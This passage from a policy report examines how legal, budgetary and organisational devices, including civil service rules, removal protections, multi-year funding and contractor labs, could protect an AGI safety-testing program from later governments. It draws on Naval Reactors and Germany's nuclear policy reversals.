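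It also argues that agencies can hardly dismiss anyone for poor work. The Department of Health and Human Services told OPM that it had dismissed five career employees for poor performance in fiscal 2022, four in 2023 and seven in 2024, out of about 90,000, or about one in 17,000 a year. In a 2024 survey, 30 percent of the department's employees said that poor performers in their unit typically stayed and continued to underperform. Across the government, only a quarter of supervisors believe they could remove a seriously underperforming employee, according to the White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*.

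Critics who commented on the draft rule replied that the surveys do not show how common poor performers are, since many employees may be complaining about the same few people. OPM answered that the question was about each person's own work unit, so a large number of units must have at least one poor performer. OPM's argument is more convincing. Some poor performers presumably resign before an agency can dismiss them, which makes the dismissal figures weaker evidence, but resignations are unlikely to account for most of the gap.

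A stronger objection is that the surveys cover the whole workforce, while the June order covers about 0.4 percent of it, nearly all at or above the highest grade of the ordinary pay scale. If poor performance is widespread, the order leaves almost all of it unaddressed, and evidence about poor performers does little to justify the order if its aim is control over policy. The Partnership for Public Service also reported that its study of at-will employment had found no consistent gains in performance.

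OPM also argues from the history of the Pendleton Act of 1883, which introduced hiring by examination but left managers largely free to dismiss people. Its drafters thought this was safe because a president who could not give the vacancy to a supporter had little reason to create one. The new schedule also keeps competitive hiring, and OPM says it bars loyalty tests and political discrimination. But this reasoning addresses patronage and not the suppression of bad news, because an official who wants to silence a safety tester benefits from the dismissal no matter who gets the job next.

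The June order also directs agencies to set aside a separate bonus pool for outstanding work by staff in the schedule. According to McKenzie, the largest federal employees' union objected that the administration could reward people who advance its goals and dismiss anyone it considers insubordinate. The effect on a tester would depend largely on whether the person awarding the bonus also had to meet a launch date.

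### Where a whistleblower can complain

Most federal employees who face retaliation for reporting wrongdoing can seek a remedy from the Office of Special Counsel, an agency outside their own chain of command. The Office of Personnel Management's *Prohibited Personnel Practices for Schedule Policy/Career Employees* (2026), a template for agency policies, excludes employees in the new schedule from doing so. Their complaints go instead to their own agency's general counsel, Defense One reported.

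Retaliation is still forbidden, and OPM officials say employees can go to court over it, but a department's own lawyers now investigate the complaints. The general counsel who leads them is usually a political appointee and defends the department when someone sues it. If an AGI project's safety manager said she had lost her job for reporting a failed test, the lawyer reviewing her complaint could be working for the person who dismissed her. Everett Kelley, the union's president, predicted that people who used to report waste and mismanagement would now be afraid to speak out. Kupor said the schedule does not interfere with whistleblower protections. There is little evidence yet for either claim.

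### The lawsuits and the next president

Unions and other groups have challenged the schedule in several lawsuits, most of which were on hold until Trump moved jobs into it. One dispute is over what counts as a policy job. Another is over whether the government can remove employees' existing protection without notice and a hearing.

An appeals court once rejected OPM's transfer of some jobs out of the normal hiring system because OPM had not justified it. This time the president made the transfer himself, which may make the order harder to overturn. The statute that lets courts strike down arbitrary agency decisions does not treat the president as an agency. Bednar suspects that the administration began with senior managers because they fit the law's wording best, and that it will add more jobs if it wins in court. OPM's original estimate of 50,000 jobs makes that plausible.

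The administration has also dismissed some employees outside the schedule, claiming that Article II of the Constitution lets the president override civil service law. In June 2026, a full federal appeals court agreed to hear a challenge to these dismissals (Wagner, 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). In October, another federal judge, Jesse Furman, ruled that such firings violate the separation of powers and civil service law (Wagner, 2026, *Judge*). If higher courts accept the administration's argument, safety testers outside Schedule Policy/Career will have much less job protection.

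The next president could abolish the schedule as quickly as Biden abolished Schedule F, and a later one could bring it back. The Congressional Research Service describes a bill, the Saving the Civil Service Act, that would limit the executive branch's power to reclassify jobs, but Congress has not passed it. Until Congress settles the matter, a safety manager hired into a protected job on an AGI project under one president could lose her protection from dismissal under the next.

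## Legal and financial devices that protect long programs

Civil service rules make a program harder for later governments to change. Congress can also protect a program by writing detailed laws, creating protected boards, providing money that lasts for years, or putting the work outside the government. Most of these devices restrain a president much more than they restrain Congress.

### Detailed statutes and riders

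A detailed statute specifies what an agency must build or which tests it must run, instead of leaving the choice to the agency's head. A president cannot repeal it by order. Both chambers of Congress have to pass a new law and the president has to sign it. In the Senate, ending debate on the new law normally takes 60 of the 100 votes. Such a statute is therefore most useful against a new president whose party lacks a large majority in Congress.

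Authorization in law is less useful when Congress no longer cares about the program. NASA stopped work on its larger rockets in 2026 while the 2010 law that called for them was still in force. The Clinch River reactor's authorization helped protect it from Jimmy Carter, but the reactor also had determined supporters in the Senate.

A rider in a spending law restricts how an agency may use the money, as the ban on ending Constellation did. For an AGI project, a rider could bar spending on a large training run until the testers have certified the previous system. Congress can pass a rider quickly because it has to pass spending laws anyway, but it can also drop the rider from the next one.

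### Fixed terms and protected boards

A fixed term, such as the eight-year term of the Navy's nuclear propulsion director, can carry an official into the next administration. But it doesn't prevent dismissal unless the law also limits the reasons for it. Donald Trump dismissed FBI director James Comey less than four years into a ten-year term.

For more than a century, Congress often combined fixed terms with for-cause protection, which lets a president remove an official only for stated faults. It usually gave this protection to bipartisan boards whose members' terms ended in different years. The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) made most of this protection unenforceable.

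The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and the law allowed a president to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He did not accuse them of any of those faults, but told them that their staying in office would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

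The Court had upheld the same protection in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, after Franklin Roosevelt dismissed a conservative commissioner who was two years into his term. The justices reasoned that the FTC mainly assisted Congress and the courts and exercised no executive power.

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump. Chief Justice John Roberts began from the Constitution's statement that "the executive Power" belongs to a president. One person cannot carry out every law, so the president needs subordinates. Roberts argued that a president can be responsible for them only if he can dismiss those he no longer trusts. He cited the debates of the First Congress in 1789, when it created the first executive departments, as evidence that this was the original understanding. He also relied on *Myers v. United States*, a 1926 case about a dismissed postmaster.

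Roberts then applied this rule to the FTC. The commission writes binding rules, decides cases against companies in its own proceedings, and sues in federal court on behalf of the United States. The majority held that all three are executive powers, so the president must be able to dismiss the commissioners at will.

The majority accepted only the observation in *Humphrey's Executor* that the president need not have the power to remove an agency's leaders if the agency "exercises no part of the executive power". The majority overruled anything else that might remain of the decision.

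The ruling directly covered only the FTC, but dozens of other boards have similar protections. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove their members at will. An early test involved Gwynne Wilcox, whom Trump dismissed from the National Labor Relations Board in 2025. Joe Biden had appointed her to a second five-year term in 2023, according to The New Republic's *Supreme Court Gives Trump More Power Over Independent Agencies* (2026). She argued that the board was different because it works much like an appeals court. On October 19, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear her case, which left in place a ruling against her, according to The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Won't Hear Challenge to NLRB Member Removal* (2026).

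### The dissent, and what protection had achieved

Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She argued that the Constitution leaves Congress and the president to decide together how much independence an agency needs, and that they had relied on *Humphrey's Executor* for 90 years. She listed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the boards likely to lose their independence.

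Sotomayor also warned that other safeguards weaken without for-cause protection. A president can get around a requirement that both parties be represented by dismissing the other party's members, and can end a member's long term at any time. Enough dismissals could leave a commission with only its chair.

Sotomayor's dissent also suggests that the lost protection had only a limited effect on policy. She pointed out that the FTC's priorities had plainly changed between the Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden administrations, even while its commissioners were protected from removal. Presidents could still choose the chair and influence the budget. A protected safety board probably could not have kept an AGI project's strategy unchanged either, but it could have kept experienced members in place and let them object without risking their jobs.

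When the Court has struck down a removal protection, it has usually left the rest of the law in force. The board then keeps its powers, but the president controls its members. In a concurring opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch asked whether Congress would have given independent agencies so much power if it had known that presidents would later control them.

Gorsuch also explained that this is hard to reverse because Congress can grant a power by a simple majority, but a president who wants to keep it can veto a law that takes it away. Overriding a veto requires two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. If Congress gives a safety board sweeping powers because the board is independent, the next president may end up controlling those powers.

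### The Federal Reserve exception

On the same day, the Court ruled the other way on the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Its seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and a president may remove them only "for cause", as the Court noted in *Trump v. Cook*. If nobody leaves early, one seat opens every two years, so a president fills two in a four-year term.

In August 2025 Trump tried to dismiss Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook, whose term runs until 2038, over an allegation that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the law protecting governors from removal without cause is constitutional. It also held that a president must tell a governor the charges and let her respond before removing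 her, and that courts may review the decision and keep her in office meanwhile. It did not decide whether Trump had sufficient cause to remove Cook.

The majority treated the Federal Reserve separately on historical grounds. The first Congresses created national banks that influenced the money supply but were not fully under the president's control, and the Court saw the Federal Reserve as their successor. Only Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases. Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority in *Slaughter*, saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings. Sotomayor, who joined the majority in *Cook*, asked in her *Slaughter* dissent why the same reasoning should apply only to monetary policy.

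The Congressional Research Service suggests that other boards may now need a similar precedent from the country's early years, and an AGI safety board would have trouble finding one.

### Which boards could still be protected

The Supreme Court left several questions open in *Slaughter*, including whether Congress may protect judges of specialized courts outside the regular judiciary, such as the Tax Court, from removal. It also recognized that some bodies Congress creates have no executive power, and noted that Congress had chartered Georgetown University. It distinguished the power to sue from powers to investigate and inform, which may serve only to assist Congress.

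A board that tested an AGI project's systems and reported the results to Congress might therefore keep its protection. Protection would be harder to defend for a board that could stop a training run, since running a government program looks like executive work. The answer isn't certain, because the majority's clearest definition of executive power involved actions against private parties, and this board would mainly restrain the government itself. Placing the project in the Defense Department would make protection less likely. Even Sotomayor accepted that courts could step in if Congress prevented a president from performing his constitutional functions "in areas like war or foreign affairs".

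Congress could also protect a single chief tester, appointed by the agency's head, from dismissal. Earlier rulings allowed such protection for some lower-ranking officers, and *Slaughter* did not address them. But Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that some of the majority's language was "exceptionally broad". A federal appeals court was due in the fall of 2026 to hear a related dispute over two dismissed immigration judges, according to CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test of presidential power* (2026).

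Voting rules may be a safer choice, though their effect would depend heavily on the wording. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can still require a quorum, or more than a simple majority, before a board acts. Suppose a five-seat safety board must approve each large training run, and a president dismisses two members who object. The remaining three cannot approve anything if the law requires four votes, but they can approve every run if it requires four-fifths of the members in office. The four-vote rule gives a president a reason to fill the seats, but it could halt useful work for months if the Senate refused to confirm anyone.

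### Money that lasts longer than a president

Congress can provide money for several years, or approve it before the year an agency needs it. This spares managers some of the yearly uncertainty that hurt the Superconducting Super Collider and ITER. But Congress can take the money back. It used to fund the Corporation for Public Broadcasting two years ahead, partly to shield it from political pressure. In July 2025, at Trump's request, Congress cancelled the corporation's funding for the next two years, about $1.1 billion. The corporation soon announced that it would close. Under the Impoundment Control Act, the Senate needs only a simple majority to approve a cancellation the president proposes, so money approved in advance may have less protection than an ordinary statute.

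Under the act, a president who proposes canceling money can withhold it for 45 days, then must release it unless Congress agrees to the cancellation. In a "pocket rescission", the president makes the proposal so close to the end of the fiscal year on September 30 that money expiring that day can lapse before he has to release it. Any proposal made after August 16 has this effect, even if Congress stays in session throughout.

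Trump did this in late August 2025 with nearly $5 billion of foreign aid. His administration argued that the act sets no deadline for a proposal. GAO had rejected that reading in 2018, because it would let a president cancel money by doing nothing until the money expired. GAO's reading fits the act's purpose better, since Congress wrote the act to stop presidents from cancelling money without its consent.

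Aid groups sued, and a district judge ordered the administration to spend the money. On September 26, 2025, the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding about $4 billion. In a brief preliminary order, the majority said the government had made a sufficient showing that the act bars such lawsuits by private groups. The Court did not finally decide whether the tactic is legal, but the money expired four days later.

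That reasoning would leave enforcement mainly to the head of GAO, who can sue under the act but has almost never done so. The clean energy companies that won in January 2026 argued instead that the Energy Department had treated them unequally. Their victory would not help a laboratory that lost its funding in an even-handed cut.

For an AGI project, money without an expiry date would be safer from a pocket rescission, because it would still be available when the 45 days ended. But a president could still spend it slowly or cut the staff who manage it, as happened at the Energy Department's clean energy demonstration office.

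### Long contracts and contractor-run laboratories

A long contract makes cancellation more expensive, but usually not by enough to prevent it. If a testing contract has $1 billion of work left and ending it would cost $150 million, an administration that considers the tests useless can still save $850 million by canceling it. Termination costs did not stop the Department of Homeland Security from ending hundreds of contracts in 2025. A contract protects a nearly finished data center better than it protects safety testing, because most of the data center's cost has already been spent, while testing is mostly paid for as it is done.

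The government also hires universities and companies to run some of its national laboratories. It usually owns the buildings and equipment, but the scientists work for the contractor, so a president cannot dismiss them directly or move their jobs into Schedule Policy/Career. The 2025 dismissals at the nuclear weapons agency did not include its contractors' employees.

Having a contractor run a government laboratory protects the laboratory better than it protects any single project there. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory survived the 1980s, but its new fusion machine never ran. A department can use its budget to change the laboratory's assignments, or choose another contractor when the contract ends. A contractor that wants to keep its contract may also be reluctant to publicize a failed safety test.

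### Natcast and the separate nonprofit

An independent nonprofit seems to offer more distance from politics, because it has its own board, staff and bank account. The Biden administration tried this for semiconductor research. Congress had told the Commerce Department to establish a national research center as a public-private consortium, and funded it in the CHIPS Act of 2022. The department chose Natcast, a nonprofit set up for the purpose in 2023, to run the center, and signed a long-term funding agreement with it in January 2025, days before Biden left office.

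In August 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced that his department would take back up to $7.4 billion from Natcast. He relied on a Justice Department opinion that the previous administration had created Natcast illegally. A 1945 law bars agencies from setting up corporations to act for them unless Congress authorizes it. Congress had asked for a consortium but had not named Natcast or explicitly told the department to create a corporation. The department acted without waiting for a court to decide, and Natcast laid off most of its employees.

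Lutnick also accused Natcast of enriching Biden's allies. The agreement was signed in the Biden administration's last week to secure the money, but the timing also made it look suspicious. Whether or not the accusation was fair, a new administration had reason to look closely at such a large agreement signed so late.

Natcast, a separate body set up to run a program, failed within eight months of a change of president, but it was a weak version of this device. A nonprofit chartered by Congress would not have had the same legal problem. If Congress had also given it an endowment at the start, the Commerce Department would have had fewer payments to stop. That would mean trusting a private board with billions of dollars before it had done any work, which Congress has rarely been willing to do. A chartered nonprofit would still have depended on the government for access to classified systems,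 which an AGI tester would need.

### Comparing the devices

If a program is covered by an international agreement, foreign governments would also object to a withdrawal. The ITER agreement probably helped keep the United States a member, but it did not guarantee its yearly payments.

| Device | Who can undo or weaken it | How fast | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed statute | Congress and the president; an agency can also ignore it if nobody objects | Usually months or years | NASA's larger rockets: failed after 16 years |
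| Rider | Congress, in the next spending law | Often within a year | Constellation: held for about 16 months |
| Fixed term alone | The president | Immediately | FBI director: failed in 2017 |
| Board with for-cause protection | The president, if the board has executive power | Immediately | FTC: failed; Federal Reserve: held |
| Multi-year or advance money | Congress; a president can delay spending | Weeks to months | Public broadcasting: failed in 2025 |
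| Long contract | The agency, which pays a settlement | Days to weeks | Homeland Security contracts: failed |
| Contractor-run laboratory | The agency, through budgets and assignments | Usually a year or more | Livermore: the laboratory survived but its fusion machine did not |
| Separate nonprofit | The agency that funds it | Weeks to months | Natcast: failed in 2025 |
| International agreement | The president or Congress, by leaving or not paying | A year for money; longer for formal exit | ITER: membership held but payments did not |

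The speeds are rough estimates, and lawsuits can change them. Combining devices protects a program most when different people would have to undo each one. For example, a protected term and a long contract would both depend largely on the executive branch, while undoing a detailed statute would also require Congress to act.

### The price of protection

Roberts gave the main democratic argument against protection in *Slaughter*. If the president controls those who carry out the laws, voters know whom to blame for bad decisions and can vote that person out. He added that officials insulated from the president are still subject to politics, because they often become more dependent on Congress. In support, he cited a 2001 article by Kagan, one of the dissenters. A president elected on a promise to build AGI more carefully would have good reason to resent a board of holdovers who wanted to go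 faster.

The dissenters answer that voters can also choose, through Congress, to insulate some decisions from the next election. Officials who expect dismissal for unwelcome advice may stop giving it. Sotomayor quoted Daniel Webster's 1835 warning that an unlimited removal power would produce "pliant subserviency". A for-cause removal rule would still let a president dismiss an official who neglected the job.

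Protection also makes mistakes harder to correct. A statute that names particular tests may still require them after researchers have found better ones, and a long contract may commit the government to keep paying for them. Congress could require the project to test for a danger and let experts choose the method, but that would let a hostile administration choose an easy test. The same devices could protect a bad safety strategy. A president who weakened the testing rules could put the weaker version into a statute, and the next president would need Congress's help to strengthen it.

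Roberts's argument is most persuasive for decisions about how much risk the country should accept, since experts have no special right to decide that for everyone else. It is less persuasive for judging whether a system passed its test, because voters cannot blame a president for ignoring a failed test if the president can dismiss the only people who would have reported it.

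## A safety program that lasted: naval nuclear propulsion

The US Navy's reactor program, usually called Naval Reactors, has kept much the same approach to safety since the late 1940s, under fourteen presidents. It designs the power plants of American nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers, trains their operators, and disposes of the plants afterwards. Its director never had the for-cause protection that the Supreme Court struck down in *Trump v. Slaughter*, so the program's stability must have other causes.

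### Rickover and the single office

Soon after the Second World War, the Navy sent Captain Hyman Rickover and several colleagues to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to learn about reactors. On August 4, 1948, it put him in charge of a new nuclear power branch. By 1949 he was also running naval reactor work for the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that controlled nuclear technology. This history comes from the program's own handbook, Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025).

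Rickover tried two reactor designs. Nautilus, the first nuclear submarine, went to sea in 1955 with a reactor cooled by pressurized water, and Seawolf followed in 1957 with one cooled by liquid metal. Water worked better, and every later American nuclear warship has used it. Pumps circulate the water through the reactor core in a closed loop, under enough pressure to stop it boiling. The hot water boils a separate supply of water, and the steam drives the ship.

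Rickover ran the program for more than 33 years, under eight presidents. Navy promotion boards passed him over for admiral in the early 1950s, and his career would probably have ended if his allies in Congress had not intervened. In 1982, when he was 82, Navy Secretary John Lehman pressed him to retire, according to *Naval Nuclear Power*, an unofficial ship-history site.

Rickover believed that responsibility could "only reside and inhere in a single individual". He gave one office responsibility for each reactor from design to disposal, so the office that chooses a cheap part also has to deal with the repairs. Headquarters makes all major technical decisions and stations its own representatives at laboratories, shipyards and contractors. A representative who finds a bad weld can report it directly to headquarters instead of going through the contractor's managers. Rickover also expected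 ship captains to write to him about reactor problems.

The program also regulates its own safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses civilian power reactors but not the Navy's. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because critics objected to one agency both promoting nuclear power and regulating it, but Naval Reactors still builds reactors and sets the safety rules for them.

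### Executive Order 12344

Ronald Reagan signed Executive Order 12344 on February 1, 1982, as Rickover was leaving, to preserve the program's "basic structure, policies, and practices" (Reagan Library, 1982). The order puts one person in charge of both the Navy's and the Energy Department's parts of the program. This director may be a civilian or a naval officer but must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion. The director has direct access to the secretaries of both departments.

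The director's term is eight years, but the two secretaries may, "with mutual concurrence, terminate or extend the term", and they don't have to give a reason. A Navy secretary who is angry about a delayed ship cannot dismiss the director without the energy secretary's agreement. The clause protects the director much less against a president, who can tell both secretaries to end the term and can replace either one who refuses.

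In 1984 Congress passed a law to keep the order in force, so a new president could not simply revoke it. When Congress later created the NNSA, the nuclear weapons agency, it made the director one of the agency's deputy administrators. But the U.S. Code section *Administrator for Nuclear Security* excludes Naval Reactors' functions from the NNSA head's authority, and the section *Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors* preserves the director's direct access to the energy secretary. The program has therefore kept its structure through several reorganizations of the kind that ended many of the agencies in David Lewis's study.

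In December 2025 Congress repealed the section that protected the order and added a similar one to the laws on the armed forces. The new section, the U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025), keeps the order in force "until changed by law", so the change appears to be administrative.

Directors have not always served the full eight years. Frank Bowman and Kirkland Donald did, but John Richardson left in 2015 after three years to become chief of naval operations, the Navy's top officer. The current director, Admiral William Houston, took over while Joe Biden was president. In February 2025 Donald Trump dismissed the chief of naval operations, Houston's superior in the Navy, but Houston stayed and was in his third year as director when he addressed a Senate subcommittee in April 2026 (Houston 2026, *Statement of Admiral William Houston*).

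### Choosing and training the operators

Houston personally interviews hundreds of officer candidates, a practice that dates back to Rickover. Those he accepts spend 24 weeks in the classroom studying subjects such as reactor physics and thermodynamics, then another 24 weeks learning to run a working reactor on land or aboard a moored training ship. Enlisted sailors follow a similar path with less advanced classes. Rickover wanted operators to understand why a procedure worked so they could handle problems the manual did not cover.

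After qualifying ashore, everyone must requalify on arriving at a ship, and crews regularly practice for accidents. An officer must pass an examination set by headquarters to qualify as an engineer, and must complete a headquarters course before commanding a nuclear-powered ship. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program had trained more than 158,000 people by the end of 2024.

This system lets headquarters maintain its standards on ships it does not command. Through it, most of the program's future leaders also learn the same way of working long before they can change it.

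### The record and who reports it

By 2025 the program had operated 273 reactors for more than 7,700 combined years, according to *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief After 25 Years*, an article from DVIDS, the military's news service. Its ships had traveled more than 178 million miles on nuclear power. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program says it has never had a reactor accident or a release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment.

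These figures come from the program itself. Outsiders have checked some of its claims about radiation. *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026) reports that past Environmental Protection Agency surveys of American harbors agreed with the Navy's results. According to the program, Johns Hopkins University expanded a study of shipyard workers to more than 370,000 people in 2022 and found no cancer risk linked to radiation. Outsiders have more trouble checking how close the reactors have come to an accident, because much of the information about their operation is classified.

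Even a perfect record over 7,700 reactor-years leaves some uncertainty about the risk of an accident. If every reactor had a constant one in 2,600 risk of an accident per year, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in that time. At that rate, a fleet of 96 reactors would have an accident about once every 27 years on average. The true risk may be far lower, but the record alone is not enough to establish that.

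Measured releases are better evidence that the program's practices have stayed the same. Each year since 1971, all American nuclear-powered ships and their bases together have released less than 0.002 curie of long-lived gamma radioactivity within 12 miles of shore. Mueller and colleagues compare that to the natural radioactivity in the top inch of soil on a half-acre lot. Ten presidents have held office in that time, and the number of nuclear-powered ships has varied widely.

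### Thresher and SUBSAFE

The program's accident count leaves out two lost submarines. Thresher sank on April 10, 1963, in 8,500 feet of water, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy's investigators thought a pipe had probably burst and let in seawater, which disabled electrical equipment and shut down the reactor. The shutdown protected the reactor but left the submarine without the power it needed to reach the surface. Its emergency system for blowing water out of the ballast tanks also failed.

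Surveys of the wreck found low levels of cobalt-60 from the reactor's cooling system in the nearby sediment, but no sign of a release from its fuel. The same was true of Scorpion, which sank in 1968 for reasons that are still disputed. The reactor program could therefore meet its own safety goal even when a submarine and its crew were lost.

The Navy responded to the loss of Thresher with SUBSAFE, a separate program for the parts of a submarine that keep water out and allow it to surface after flooding. Builders must document that materials and work meet the requirements before the Navy certifies the submarine. SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization* reports testimony that the Navy has never lost a certified submarine to a safety or maintenance problem. Scorpion, which was also lost, had not been fully certified. Staff still attend a yearly training session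 about Thresher.

### Cheating on examinations

In 2014 the Navy disclosed that sailors who taught at its reactor training site in South Carolina had been sharing answers to a qualification exam. It expelled dozens of them from the nuclear program. The cheating had gone on for years before a sailor who had been offered the answers reported it.

The case weakens any claim that careful selection and training are enough to make people follow the rules. Relying so heavily on examinations also gives people a reason to cheat. No reactor accident followed, perhaps because operators also had to show their skills in practice and the reactors are stable enough to tolerate some mistakes.

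### What the Columbia board saw

NASA was already studying how the Navy handled risk when it lost the shuttle Columbia on February 1, 2003, but the study had not yet changed NASA's own practices. Its team had examined SUBSAFE in the second half of 2002 and then turned to Naval Reactors, according to NASA (2003).

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) compared NASA with three organizations that it thought managed high risk well, including Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE. Naval Reactors encouraged engineers to report bad news and voice dissent, and if nobody disagreed, managers had to look for weaknesses themselves. It had also taught thousands of its people about the 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger.

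The board found that safety staff at NASA had often accepted serious risks without enough evidence. Foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had come to treat these strikes as acceptable. NASA had an independent safety office at headquarters, but its field safety offices got most of their money from the programs they were supposed to check. GAO had criticized this arrangement in 1990, and NASA had not fixed it.

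The board recommended an independent technical authority for the Shuttle to control technical requirements and any exceptions to them. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Naval Reactors both develops and regulates reactors, so it is not independent in quite the same sense. But its engineers do not depend on a ship's captain for their budget, and they can refuse to approve a reactor even if the fleet wants the ship at sea.

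The comparison may be a little unfair to NASA, because Columbia's last mission was only the 113th shuttle flight, while the Navy had thousands of reactor-years of experience. But the board's criticism of NASA's safety offices is still valid, because NASA could have changed how it funded them without more flight experience.

### Why the approach lasted

The program's legal form explains less of its durability than it seems to, because the program had already kept the same approach for more than three decades before Reagan's order. Since then, no president is known to have tried to remove a director over a safety dispute, so the removal clause remains largely untested. The law probably mattered most when Congress created the NNSA, because it gave the program's defenders an existing structure to preserve.

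Culture is a more popular explanation, but it is hard to test. The political scientist Todd La Porte called organizational culture a "slippery concept" (quoted in NASA 2006). Observers may also infer a good culture from a program's good record and then use the culture to explain the record. NASA's history suggests that culture alone doesn't last, since the agency had a reputation for the world's best safety engineering before Apollo. Naval Reactors renews its culture through hiring, repeated training and long careers, which are easier to observe and copy than the culture itself.

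The Navy also needs the reactors and has strong reasons to want them safe. Crews live close to the core, and more than 150 foreign ports accept the ships partly because of their safety record. In May 2026 the Navy decided on nuclear power for a new class of surface warship, according to TWZ's *Nuclear-Powered Trump Class Battleships Will Reverse One Of The Navy's Largest Mistakes* (2026). But a customer's need can create pressure to rush, as it did in missile defense.

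The Soviet navy needed its submarines just as badly, and most of them also used pressurized-water reactors. It still had several fatal reactor accidents, including a loss of coolant aboard K-19 in 1961 and an explosion during refueling in 1985. Strong demand and this type of reactor were therefore not enough to ensure safety, and the difference in results is some of the best evidence that American design standards and training mattered.

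Support from both parties in Congress has kept Naval Reactors' funding steady. The Department of Energy's *Naval Reactors FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $2.39 billion, up 12 percent from the $2.13 billion Congress provided for fiscal 2026. The same administration proposed cutting NASA's budget by almost a quarter. Nearly all the requested money would remain available until spent. Most of the increase would pay for a new building in Idaho for used fuel, while funding to clean up old sites would fall by about a third. Houston told senators that many important facilities date from the program's first years and need replacing, and that keeping skilled staff is getting harder.

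The technology helped keep Rickover's approach stable after he chose it. Engineers have refined the same basic design since the 1950s, and they can detect tiny traces of radioactivity long before anyone gets hurt. Clear warning signs like these make a safety rule easier to defend to a new administration. But the technology was new when Rickover set his standards, so its maturity cannot explain why he set them so high.

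### What another program could copy

The naval program's arrangements don't depend on nuclear physics, so Congress could give another program one office responsible for everything from design to disposal, inspectors who report to headquarters, and money that does not expire. It could also require two department heads to agree before removing the director.

The most useful part of the order may be its requirement that the director have experience in the field. It prevents a president from appointing a complete outsider, and the Navy has always chosen someone who rose through its own nuclear program. A new program would have no such pool of candidates at first. One drawback of the rule is that insiders may be slow to question standards they have followed all their careers.

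Rickover's contribution would be much harder to reproduce. He took a nuclear submarine to sea less than seven years after the Navy gave him his branch, and that success won him supporters in Congress who helped keep him in office for decades. By the time he left, most of the program's senior people had learned their jobs under him. A law can give a director eight years, but Rickover had more than four times as long to establish his standards. He also worked with a technology that changed slowly enough for those standards to remain useful.

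## Germany's nuclear exit and technology programs in one-party states

Most of the reversals described so far happened in the United States, where presidents serve fixed terms and Congress votes on funding every year. Other political systems might be steadier. In Germany, parliament elects the chancellor, who usually leads a coalition with a majority there, so the same parties control the executive and most legislation. In China, one party has governed since 1949 and no election can remove it. The Soviet Communist Party held power in a similar way for about seventy years.

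Germany changed its nuclear power policy three times in ten years, twice under the same chancellor.

| Year of law | Governing parties | Decision | Expected end of nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Social Democrats and Greens | Limit what each reactor may produce | About 2022 |
| 2010 | Christian Democrats and Free Democrats | Let reactors run longer | 2030s |
| 2011 | Christian Democrats and Free Democrats | Cancel the extension and close eight reactors | End of 2022 |
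| 2022 | Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats | Keep the last three reactors running briefly | April 2023 |

### From the first exit to the second

The Social Democrats (SPD) and the Greens formed a government in 1998. The Greens had grown out of the protests against nuclear power. They had won only 6.7 percent of the vote, but the SPD needed a partner for a majority. The reactors had unlimited licenses with strong legal guarantees. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Germany*, an industry account, the Greens threatened to restrict those licenses without compensation if the government's talks with the utilities failed. In June 2000 the government and the utilities agreed that the reactors would close eventually but could run undisturbed until then.

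The agreement became law in April 2002. It banned new reactors and capped how much more electricity each existing one could produce, based on an average life of 32 years, according to *The nuclear phase-out in Germany*, a history by BASE, the federal office for nuclear waste safety. A reactor's closing date therefore depended on how much electricity it produced each year. A 1.4-gigawatt reactor running at 90 percent of its capacity produces about 11 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. With 110 TWh left, it could run ten more years, or about eleven at 80 percent.

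The Christian Democrats (CDU), then in opposition, promised to revoke the law. Their leader, Angela Merkel, became chancellor in 2005, but her first coalition was with the SPD, so the law stayed. She could change it only after the 2009 election, when the CDU and its Bavarian sister party formed a coalition with the Free Democrats (FDP), who also supported nuclear power. The new government extended the lives of the seven oldest reactors by eight years and those of the other ten by 14 years, according to Clean Energy Wire's *The history behind Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2021). The government still intended to phase out nuclear power eventually. It kept the ban on new reactors and called nuclear power a "bridging technology" on the way to renewable energy.

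The extension became law in December 2010. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Three days later Merkel's government suspended the extension for three months. It also took the seven oldest reactors off the grid. An eighth, Krümmel, was already idle.

Merkel had an electoral reason to act quickly. On March 27 her party, the CDU, faced an election in Baden-Württemberg, a rich state it had governed for 58 years, and large protests against nuclear power were under way across the country. The CDU lost control of the state to the Greens anyway. Merkel told parliament in June that Fukushima had changed her view of the risk, and the timing of her decision fits that explanation as well as the electoral one. German reactors were no more dangerous than in December, but the accident showed that operators in a rich, technically advanced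 country could lose control of several reactors at once.

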